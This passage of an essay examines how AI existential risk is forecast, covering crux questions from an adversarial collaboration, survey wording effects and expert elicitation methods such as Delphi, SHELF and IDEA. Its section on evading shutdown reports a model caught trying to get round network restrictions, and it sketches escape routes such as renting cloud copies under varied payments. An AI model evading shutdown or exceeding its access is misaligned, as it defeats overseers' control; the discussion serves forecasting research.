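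A conditional tree puts several such questions in sequence, and each question can depend on the answer to the one before it. If the warning event happens, Ana might want to know whether governments respond by requiring outside tests. If it doesn't, she might care more about whether AI can do a month of research unaided.

| Warning event? | Next question | Chance of this path | Ana's risk estimate |
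|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Governments require outside tests | 15% | 25% |
| Yes | They do not | 10% | 50% |
| No | AI does a month of research unaided | 30% | 24% |
| No | It does not | 45% | 9% |

The four estimates, weighted by their chances, still average 20%, but the expected movement has grown from 7.5 points to 9.9. The tree also shows that a warning followed by inaction would alarm Ana far more than a warning alone, which a list of separate cruxes would not show. However, each extra layer of yes-or-no questions doubles the number of paths, so ten layers would need 1,024 estimates, and few people could make that many sensibly.

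### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree agree in advance on what evidence would change each person's view, often with a neutral referee. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran one in April and May 2023. AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged with each other. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results of the collaboration in March 2024, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), followed.

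The institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the institute expected them to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested many of them. Neither group was a random sample, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them isn't a finding, but what happened to it is.

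Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a forum, and every two weeks each of them had a call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the opposing view and then propose cruxes. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Outside events contributed to even this small convergence. GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to react, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the policy response to AI risk as their reason.

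The narrow definition of catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the population under one million, or the world economy under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to the focus on extinction, which they thought perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes. The objection is fair, but the disagreement remained under a looser definition. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%.

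Participants and moderators suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and gave four questions about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the chance of a yes and their risk estimate if the answer was yes. The researchers then used the rule above to calculate the estimate for a no. This saves time but can magnify mistakes. If someone thinks a yes is 80% likely, a one-point error in their estimate for a yes shifts the calculated estimate for a no by four points.

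These are the group medians for some of the questions, all of which close by the end of 2030. Each median can be a different person's estimate, so the numbers within a row may not satisfy the rule.

| Question | Concerned: chance of yes | Risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
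| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The growth question was one of six that had no value to the median participant on either side. More than half of each side thought it irrelevant to the risk. Many saw no clear link between economic growth and danger from AI, and many thought 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising, since the United States had managed it in the late 1990s. Another of the six was whether the US government would require tests before AI systems are released, a subject that takes up much of the policy debate.

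For each group, the most valuable question closing by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The superforecaster question gave the median sceptic 1.15% of the possible information, and the question about alignment researchers gave the median concerned participant 2.43%. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only in response to surprising news. That makes sense, but a crux about opinion doesn't identify which news would change the opinion. And if everyone in a group is waiting for the others to change their minds, the group may respond slowly to evidence that all of them have seen.

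Questions did better when matched to individuals. Half of the concerned participants had at least one question worth 5.3% or more of the maximum, and half of the sceptics had one worth 9.5% or more. These questions usually differed from person to person, which makes it harder to settle the argument with a single test.

### How much of the gap a crux can close

A crux is ideal for two people if they disagree only about whether the event will happen. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI brought explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% if it didn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know in 2030 whether it happened, they will agree almost completely about the risk.

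No question in the study came close to this. The best candidate was the one about replication, resources and shutdown, which named ARC Evals (the evaluation group now called METR) or any similar project. Counting its short and long versions together, it was the most convergent question for 49 of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The researchers illustrate its effect with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael.

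| | Chance of yes | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They start 22.7 points apart. A yes would leave them about 30 points apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A no would leave them 19 points apart. To average these outcomes, the researchers combine the two forecasts of a yes into one by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, a narrowing of one point in 22.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points. They get this by taking 5.35% off the original gap, but the 5.35% comes from their logarithmic measure of disagreement and doesn't convert exactly into points.)

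Even that one point depends on whose forecast is used. The expected gap doesn't narrow at all under Yael's forecast of 31.5%, since nobody can consistently expect their own estimate to fall, but it narrows to 20.9 points under Blake's 15%. All of the expected convergence therefore comes from Blake thinking the event is less likely than Yael does, and so expecting Yael's estimate to fall. They mostly disagree about how dangerous the world would be after either answer.

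The answers to some questions would probably widen the disagreement. If the named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the estimate of a concerned participant called Riley would fall from 30% to 15%, and if they didn't, it would rise to about 34%. The sceptic Claire would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both think the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, so the gap between Riley and Claire would probably grow. Participants also disagreed about whether some events should raise or lower their estimates. Asked about world economic growth above 15% in any year before 2070, ten said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Concerned participants took such growth as a sign of very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

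### What counts as evading shutdown

The replication question required AI models to be able to evade deactivation "in the wild", but a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary could not tell how hard that was meant to be. A system might pass by renting space from several cloud companies under different payment methods, so that the surviving copies replace any that someone shuts down. Or it might have to break into secured private computing clusters and run itself across them, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers and be far harder than the other two conditions. A participant called Wesley had the same trouble during the project, and wrote that the forecast varied "massively" with what counted as resisting shutdown.

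If Yael had the easy version in mind and Blake the hard one, part of the gap between 31.5% and 15% comes from how they read the question, and the expected convergence comes entirely from that gap. Vague wording can also distort the risk estimates themselves. Someone who already fears AI will picture a yes as a system defying a government, while someone who doesn't will picture a test passed on a technicality. The sceptic James gave the second reading explicitly, saying that the abilities might be present in a "Yes, but only barely" form.

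The question was still unresolved in October 2026. It could resolve yes at any time, but it can't resolve no until it closes on 31 December 2030, and a no is the result that would bring most pairs' estimates closer together. Some evidence from 2026 is relevant but doesn't settle the question. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol estimated how long a task the model could complete, which isn't one of the three abilities. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 caught rare attempts to get round network restrictions or to gain illegitimate access to a service. Evidence that a model sometimes tries such things is much weaker than an evaluator's conclusion that it could survive outside its developer's control.

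The passing of time alone is weak evidence. If Yael had thought a yes was equally likely at any point up to the deadline, reaching October 2026 without one would cut the chance of a yes from 31.5% to about 20%, and the risk estimate from 22.9% to about 21.7%. The fall would be smaller if Yael expected the abilities to appear late in the decade.

The answer to the war question is also still no. The question requires a declared war that has lasted at least a year by January 2030, so the war would have to start by January 2029. The testing question concerned the US government, so Illinois's audit law doesn't settle it, and the median participant on each side had said that the answer wouldn't matter.

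So far, accuracy on short-run questions hasn't shown which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### What the two groups disagreed about

Misunderstanding explains little of the gap. At the end of the project, each group listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other had used. The groups also agreed that very capable AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

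They differed sharply about timing. The institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of at least one of these at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. But the concerned group put 35% on the years before 2100, where the sceptics put 7.6%. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would go on needing people, that robotics would lag behind, and that killing everyone would be very hard. (The word "displace" has its own problems. A reader asked whether it covered people who freely chose to follow the advice of trustworthy AI systems.)

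The two groups reached their dates from different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with what happened to other large mammals once humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues add that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. This claim started a useful dispute among readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's post.

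One reader suspected special pleading unless the concerned group also trusted long arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the historical record has to explain why it will happen, and that the explanation takes several steps. The first answered that this may be so, but long arguments about the future usually fail, and one that doesn't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough to be an exception. I think this is a strong point, but a limited one, because those records come from questions that closed within a year or two.

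According to a further comment, the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments omitted the view, held by some of that group, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics thought extinction improbable because it requires many things to go wrong. People overestimate the chance that every step in a series will succeed. The concerned group could be making this error if disaster depends on a long series of steps, and the sceptics could be making it if safety does.

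### Reciprocal scoring

Even with cruxes, forecasters must wait until 2030 for a score. Under reciprocal scoring, teams predict each other's medians and get a score in days. One worry is that this rewards guessing what others will say. Keynes illustrated the problem with an imaginary newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces and win by coming closest to the most popular choice. A sensible entrant ignores her own taste and guesses what the other entrants will guess.

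Suppose a forecaster reports $r$, the other team's median turns out to be $m$, and her penalty is $(r-m)^2$. Her best report is whatever she expects $m$ to be. If everyone expects everyone else to write 50%, then everyone does best by writing 50%, even if their own analysis gives a different number. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no one can do better by changing only their own answer. Forecasters could also settle on a well-known published figure in the same way.

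Karger and colleagues try to design the rules so that only one equilibrium remains, by making collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. If a forecaster can't coordinate with the other team, and knows that it consists of careful people much like her own teammates, she has little to go on except the question itself. The argument also requires that forecasters care about the result, and Karger and colleagues expect effort to depend on both the rewards and the wish to reduce the risk.

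In a 2021 comparison of the method with ordinary scoring, the two kinds of score were highly correlated, at least in the short run. This is encouraging, but the comparison is possible only on questions that resolve, so it can't show that the correlation holds for forecasts about 2100.

The harder objection is that both teams may share an error. Suppose the true risk is 10%, both teams believe it is 4%, and one member has noticed the evidence for 10%. If she expects the other team to miss that evidence, she scores best by writing 4%, so the rule rewards her for withholding the information the organisers wanted.

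Karger and colleagues would trust the scores only where they prove useful, by reducing noise or bias or by predicting events that can be checked. They also propose "shadowing", or pairing each forecast of an event with a prediction of the other team's forecast. When an event resolves, organisers can check whether people who are good at predicting their peers' forecasts are also good at predicting events. This would reveal a general tendency to follow the crowd, but not a mistake that affects only beliefs about the distant future, such as a shared assumption that the world changes slowly.

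The adversarial collaboration shows how far apart two high-scoring estimates could be. Two teams drawn from its sceptics would probably agree on a figure near 0.1%, and two teams drawn from its concerned group on one near 20%. Both pairs could score well, though one figure is some 200 times the other. Mixing the groups doesn't solve the problem. At the end of the project, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the median of all 22 participants was 2.2%, which none of them had given. A few more participants from either group would have moved the median well into that group's range, so a forecaster predicting it would have needed to know who was on the panel more than anything about AI.

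## Questioning a panel of experts

The 22 people in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks on a few dozen questions. Many of the best-known estimates of AI risk come from a much quicker process, in which thousands of researchers get a survey by email and answer it once, alone. A large survey averages out a lot of noise, but it doesn't show why people disagree or whether they understood the questions in the same way, and it gives them no chance to correct mistakes.

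### How wording changes a survey's answers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published in leading AI venues. Random subsets of respondents received different wordings of the same question (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Because the subsets were random, any large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

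One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled view could answer both versions consistently, yet the 50% point was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047, which was 24 years away, combines the answers from both halves.

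Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. "Full automation of labor" means that, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave each milestone a 50% chance:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
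| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

On a natural reading the dates are in the wrong order, because machines that can do every task can do every job made up of those tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date.

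Medians can be misleading, as the answers to the extinction questions show. One question was about the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another was about the same outcome, but only if it came from people's inability to control AI. The second is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but its median in 2023 was 10% and the median for the first was 5%. These medians exaggerate the apparent conjunction error, because the full answers are much closer together. In the first group, 47% gave at least 10%, compared with 51% in the second, and chance alone could produce a gap of that size. People like round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few respondents choose 10% instead of 5%.

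The newest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, needs the same care. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, summarises the results. The median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%. A journalist could report this as a doubling of the risk, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

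About 10% of the 19,874 invitations led to a reply, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts found its names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that the sample may also be biased towards researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the traits they could check, but it doesn't show whether people worried about AI risk were more likely to open an email about it.

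### Answer formats for very small probabilities

Many people think human extinction through AI is possible but extremely unlikely, and the probability they give can depend almost entirely on the answer format. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of various disasters by 2100. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them ten examples of probabilities. These included the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction from AI was then 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

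Neither figure is very reliable. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, so they may write 1% when they mean "almost impossible". But the list of rare events could have lowered the second set of answers just as much, through anchoring. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A better design would have four groups, two answering in percentages and two in odds. In each pair, one group would see rare events as examples and the other would see common ones.

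One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected, because they are more used to probabilities and many had already thought about the question. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change the answer by a factor of 600. Older evidence also suggests that experts are affected. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of real patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. Clinicians given a scale with more room for small probabilities gave lower estimates. Teaching clinicians how to make such judgements did not remove the effect.

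It is harder to learn about formats by comparing different surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts extinction question by choosing a range instead of writing a number. The median answer was 40% to 60%. But these people had chosen to attend an event on the subject, they answered more than two years after the AI Impacts survey, and their question had an extra qualification, so nobody can tell how much the ranges affected the median.

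The organiser of a small panel can catch inconsistent estimates by asking each expert for the same probability as a percentage and as odds, then pointing out any conflict. An expert who has written both "1%" and "1 in a million" has to decide which one she means. This checking takes a procedure with more than one step, and three are in common use. Delphi keeps the experts apart throughout, SHELF brings them together to agree on one answer, and IDEA lets them talk but collects their final answers separately.

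### Delphi

Suppose a ministry wants to know how many months it will take, after a company releases a powerful new model, for someone to publish a free model with similar abilities. The organiser of a Delphi study first defines "similar" and "free", then recruits perhaps 20 people. She needs a rule for who counts as an expert. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 participants, required at least two years of work on AI risk or at least three substantial publications. She then briefs the panel, usually with a written document that gives the definitions and some background, so that everyone answers the same question.

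In the first round, each expert writes down an estimate and the reasons for it without knowing what anyone else thinks. This guards against anchoring on a colleague's number. The organiser then sends everyone the median, the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and a summary of the reasons without names. Leaving out the names is meant to prevent deference, because panellists can't tell whether an argument came from a junior researcher or a famous professor. Sharing the reasons also spreads information. For example, if one panellist knows that a company has already promised to publish such a model, the others can take this into account.

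Everyone then answers again. In many versions, experts whose answers still lie outside the middle half of the group's answers must explain why, which makes it harder for the rest to ignore someone who knows something they don't. The rounds continue for a fixed number or until the answers stop changing. The organiser takes the median of the last round, so that one extreme answer hardly affects the result.

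This works well to limit the influence of high-status or loud panellists, but the experts can't question one another. If someone has misread the definition of "free", the mistake may go uncorrected in every round, because the others can't detect it from a number alone. The organiser also has a good deal of influence, since panellists see only the arguments she includes in the summary. The answers may also stop changing because people are tired of the questionnaire.

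### SHELF

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, for small groups that meet with a trained facilitator. The organiser chooses people whose knowledge covers different parts of the problem and records any interests they have in the result. For the ministry's question, she might want someone who trains models, someone who follows the companies' business plans and someone who knows the relevant law. Before the meeting, everyone receives the same file of evidence, so that the answers depend less on what each person remembers. The group also practises on a question with a known answer, partly so that people who have never expressed a belief as a probability distribution can make their first mistakes before the real question.

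Each expert then works alone. In one common version, the expert starts with the lowest and highest plausible values, say 1 month and 36 months. Starting with the extremes is meant to guard against overconfidence, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The expert then chooses the median, the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, say 9 months. Finally, the expert splits each half, say at 6 and 15 months, to get four ranges that should be equally likely: 1 to 6, 6 to 9, 9 to 15 and 15 to 36 months. An expert who would much rather bet on the first range than on the last has made a mistake and can move the boundaries.

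The facilitator fits a curve to each set of numbers and shows all the curves to the group. The experts explain why they differ, then agree on a single distribution representing what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Nobody has to give up a personal view. A person who still expects 4 months can accept that a fair observer would give some weight to the colleague who expects 20. The facilitator then tells the group some consequences of the agreed curve, such as "this gives a one-in-ten chance of less than 3 months", because a curve that fits the numbers can still imply something that nobody believes.

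A distribution can also preserve a disagreement that a single number would hide. If half of the group expects about 2 months and the other half about 30, the observer's distribution can have two humps, whereas a median might fall at 16 months, which no one expects. The weakness of SHELF is that the group negotiates the final curve in person, so a confident speaker can pull it towards their own view. The result depends heavily on whether the facilitator notices.

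### IDEA and the four-part question

Mark Burgman and colleagues at the University of Melbourne developed IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. It combines the private answers of Delphi with the conversation of SHELF:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the evidence and answers alone, which prevents anchoring on other people's answers.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows all the answers without names, and the group talks about why they differ, in a meeting or by email. This is the step that can reveal a misread question or a missing fact.
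3. **Estimate.** Each expert answers again in private. Nobody has to defend a first answer in public or agree with the most senior person present.
4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the second answers by arithmetic, often a simple average, so the group doesn't have to bargain over a number.

Burgman's own research influenced how IDEA panels choose their members. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), he and his colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, and then tested them. The experts largely agreed on who was best, but these rankings were a poor guide to who actually did well. IDEA organisers therefore try to recruit people with varied backgrounds and don't rely on reputation. (Analysts can also test experts and give the better ones more weight.)

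Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used IDEA with cybersecurity experts and put people from the same organisation into separate groups. They kept the groups small because some members' opinions tend to get lost in groups of more than five. For each question, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. The discussion did not reveal that two experts had misunderstood the question. This emerged only in conversations after the workshop, and the researchers had to exclude the two experts' answers.

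When the answer is a quantity, IDEA asks for it in four parts. Take the question "In what percentage of ransomware attacks on US hospitals in 2027 will the hospital turn away emergency patients?" An expert might answer as follows:

- Realistically, what is the lowest this figure could be? *20%*
- Realistically, what is the highest it could be? *50%*
- What is your best guess? *30%*
- How confident are you that the true figure lies between your lowest and highest values? *60%*

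The order matters for the same reason as in SHELF. The last part is more unusual, because most methods tell experts to give a range that they are 80% or 90% sure of. In *When 90% Confidence Intervals are 50% Certain* (2005), Karl Teigen and Magne Jørgensen found that people gave ranges of about the same width whatever level of confidence the researchers requested. When asked afterwards how sure they were of their "90%" ranges, people sometimes said 50% or less. It therefore makes sense to let people choose a range and then say how sure they are of it.

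Experts will state different levels of confidence, so the organiser has to convert their ranges to a common level before averaging them. The usual method stretches each side of the range in proportion. If $B$ is the best guess, $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest values, $c$ is the stated confidence and $c'$ is the common level, then

$$L' = B - (B-L)\frac{c'}{c}, \qquad U' = B + (U-B)\frac{c'}{c}$$

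To convert the hospital answer from 60% to 80% confidence, the organiser multiplies both distances by $80/60$, or about 1.33. The lower limit becomes $30 - 10 \times 1.33 = 16.7$ and the upper limit $30 + 20 \times 1.33 = 56.7$, so the new range is about 17% to 57%.

This calculation assumes that each extra point of confidence widens the range by the same amount. That would be true if the expert's belief were spread evenly on each side of her best guess, up to a fixed limit. At 100% confidence, the range would then be 13% to 63%, but she never ruled out values outside it. If her belief thins out gradually on each side, like a bell curve, the correct factor is 1.52 and the 80% range is about 15% to 60%. The difference is modest here but grows at higher confidence levels. At 95%, the proportional method gives 14% to 62% and the bell curve gives 7% to 77%.

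Stretching a range is more of a problem when the probabilities are small. Suppose an expert's best guess is 3%, with a range of 1% to 10% and a confidence of 50%. Stretching the range to 80% confidence multiplies the distances from the best guess by 1.6 and gives a lower limit of −0.2%, which the organiser would have to cut off at zero. If the organiser stretches the ratios instead, the range becomes 0.5% to 21%. For a serious AI risk, a lower limit of 0.5% is very different from one of zero.

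The method also assumes that the stated 60% is accurate. If the expert is overconfident, the new range will be too narrow whichever curve the organiser uses. The fourth part, the confidence question, makes sense only if there is a true figure that could lie inside the range. A single event either happens or doesn't, so when the answer is the probability of one event, IDEA panels normally ask only for the lowest, highest and best estimates.

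### Evidence that the procedures work

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the controlled studies of Delphi in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). In twelve studies, Delphi was more accurate than combining the answers of people who had no contact with each other. It was less accurate in two studies and tied in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, Delphi was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found that it had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

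This count of wins doesn't show how much accuracy improved. Many of the experiments also used students, general-knowledge questions and feedback that contained only numbers, so they were rather unlike a panel of specialists exchanging reasons. A later experiment suggests that the gain may be small. Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong, in *Comparing Face-to-face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task* (2011), gave 227 people ten factual questions with percentages as answers. Delphi beat face-to-face meetings on two questions and did about equally well on the other eight, and the methods did not differ significantly overall. However, Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of the answers people had given beforehand.

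The best evidence for IDEA's four-part question comes from three studies by Andrew Speirs-Bridge, Burgman and colleagues, in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010). Epidemiologists and public health specialists estimated rates of infectious disease, and ecologists and biologists estimated populations of marine invertebrates. Their ranges, rescaled to 80% confidence, contained the truth 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than in earlier research. In the two studies that compared formats, the four-part question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations relative to the three-part one. Because there were so few experts, the uncertainty range for that figure is 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be negligible or very large.

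Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the whole procedure in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018). They randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, which forecast 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Group averages almost always beat individuals, and individuals and groups both improved after discussion. In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for Structured Expert Judgement* (2017), Anca Hanea and colleagues tested IDEA on questions from the US intelligence forecasting tournament and also found that accuracy improved after discussion. Comparing first and second answers can't show exactly what caused the gain, because people also had more time to think and look things up between rounds.

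In *Predicting and Reasoning about Replicability Using Structured Groups* (2023), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues had five groups of five people use IDEA to predict whether 25 published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The groups were right 84% of the time. That is impressive for a difficult task, but all five groups used IDEA, so nobody knows how well the same people would have done with another procedure. SHELF has been tested less in this way. The case for it rests more on experience and on separate evidence for steps such as private first answers.

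### Learning or conformity

Answers nearly always move closer together between rounds. Supporters of Delphi think this happens because people learn from one another, while critics think people are giving in to the group. Fred Woudenberg concluded in his review *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) that panels reach consensus mainly because showing people the group's median pressures them to conform.

The narrowing can't settle the argument, because answers can draw closer together whether experts give in to the group or learn from each other. Suppose the true value is 8 and five experts say 2, 3, 4, 9 and 12. The median is 4. If everyone gives in and moves halfway to the median, the answers become 3, 3.5, 4, 6.5 and 8. They are closer together, but the median is still 4 and the mean has moved from 6 to 5, further from the true value. If instead the three lowest experts learn something from the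 other two and move up to 4, 5 and 7, the answers also draw closer together, but the median rises to 7.

If people only move towards the median and nobody crosses it, the median can't change, however strong the pressure to conform. So if a panel's median becomes more accurate between rounds, something other than simple conformity must have happened. Delphi's twelve wins out of sixteen are therefore some evidence of learning, at least in the studies that used medians. One explanation is that people who know less tend to change their estimates more readily than people who know more.

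But participants can also conform to the group. In the early 1970s, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant ran a Delphi study about the goals of a school of education and falsely told the participants that one unpopular goal had received a high rating. The participants then rated it well above average. Rowe, Wright and Andy McColl looked for both effects in *Judgment Change During Delphi-like Procedures* (2005). Forecasts became more accurate over the rounds when people saw feedback from others, but not when they only answered again. However, the majority also pulled the minority towards its view when the majority was wrong, whether the feedback contained only numbers or reasons as well.

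Reasons may still help in another way. In an earlier experiment, published in 1996, Rowe and Wright found that people who received reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received only a median, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. This is a good argument for the written explanations in Delphi and the discussion in IDEA, and against studies that send round only a median and ask everyone to think again.

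Panels don't always converge, at least on AI risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the disagreement in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament persisted through four months of discussion, although both sides had incentives to share their best arguments. People with firm opinions and a group that shares them can evidently resist considerable outside pressure. Members of each camp may still have conformed to one another, which a comparison between the camps would not detect.

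An organiser can check for some of this by publishing the panel's answers from before and after the discussion, with the reasons people gave for changing their minds. Including a few questions that will resolve within months also helps. If the panel's second answers to those questions are no more accurate than its first, there is little reason to prefer its second answer about a catastrophe.

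## Combining and weighting the answers

A panel usually has to report a single figure, and the organiser's choice of average can change that figure more than any one expert does. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 12.2% and their median is 1%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. The organiser turns each probability $p_i$ into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the $n$th root and turns the result back into a probability:

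$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

This gives 1.6%. The averages also react differently when an expert leaves or changes an answer.

| Average | All five | Without the expert who said 50% | If one 0.1% becomes 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.2% | 2.8% | 12.2% |
| Median | 1% | 0.55% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 0.58% | 0.41% |

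Removing one expert changes any of these averages by at most a factor of 5.5, whereas switching from the median to the mean changes the answer by a factor of 12.

### What each average treats as signal

The mean makes sense if one of the five experts is right and each is equally likely to be that one. The overall probability is then 12.2%, and a government deciding how much to spend on prevention could reasonably use that figure. But 10 of the 12.2 percentage points come from the expert who said 50%, so the mean is a poor choice if that person may have misread the question or exaggerated to make a point.

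The median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, so it would stay at 1% even if the two most worried experts both said 99%. This protects against careless or strategic answers, and the median describes the typical panellist's view well. But it is a bad guide to spending if the worried minority has good reasons for its estimates.

The geometric mean of odds compares estimates by their ratios, so a step from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as a step from 1% to 9%. It suits experts who have weighed the same evidence and whose errors are multiplicative, with some too high and others too low by a factor of three. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) mentions another argument for geometric pooling, that it is "externally Bayesian", meaning that the organiser gets the same answer by pooling before or after updating on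 new evidence. Suppose a test gives a result that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Updating the pooled 1.6% gives 14%, and so does pooling the five updated estimates. With the arithmetic mean, updating the pooled 12.2% gives 58%, but averaging the updated estimates gives only 31%. The order wouldn't matter for the arithmetic mean if the organiser also gave more weight to the experts who had found the result less surprising, but few organisers do.

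The weakness of pooling odds is how it handles very low estimates. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled figure zero, whatever the other experts answer. This average is also more sensitive than the other two averages to the effect of answer formats on very small probabilities.

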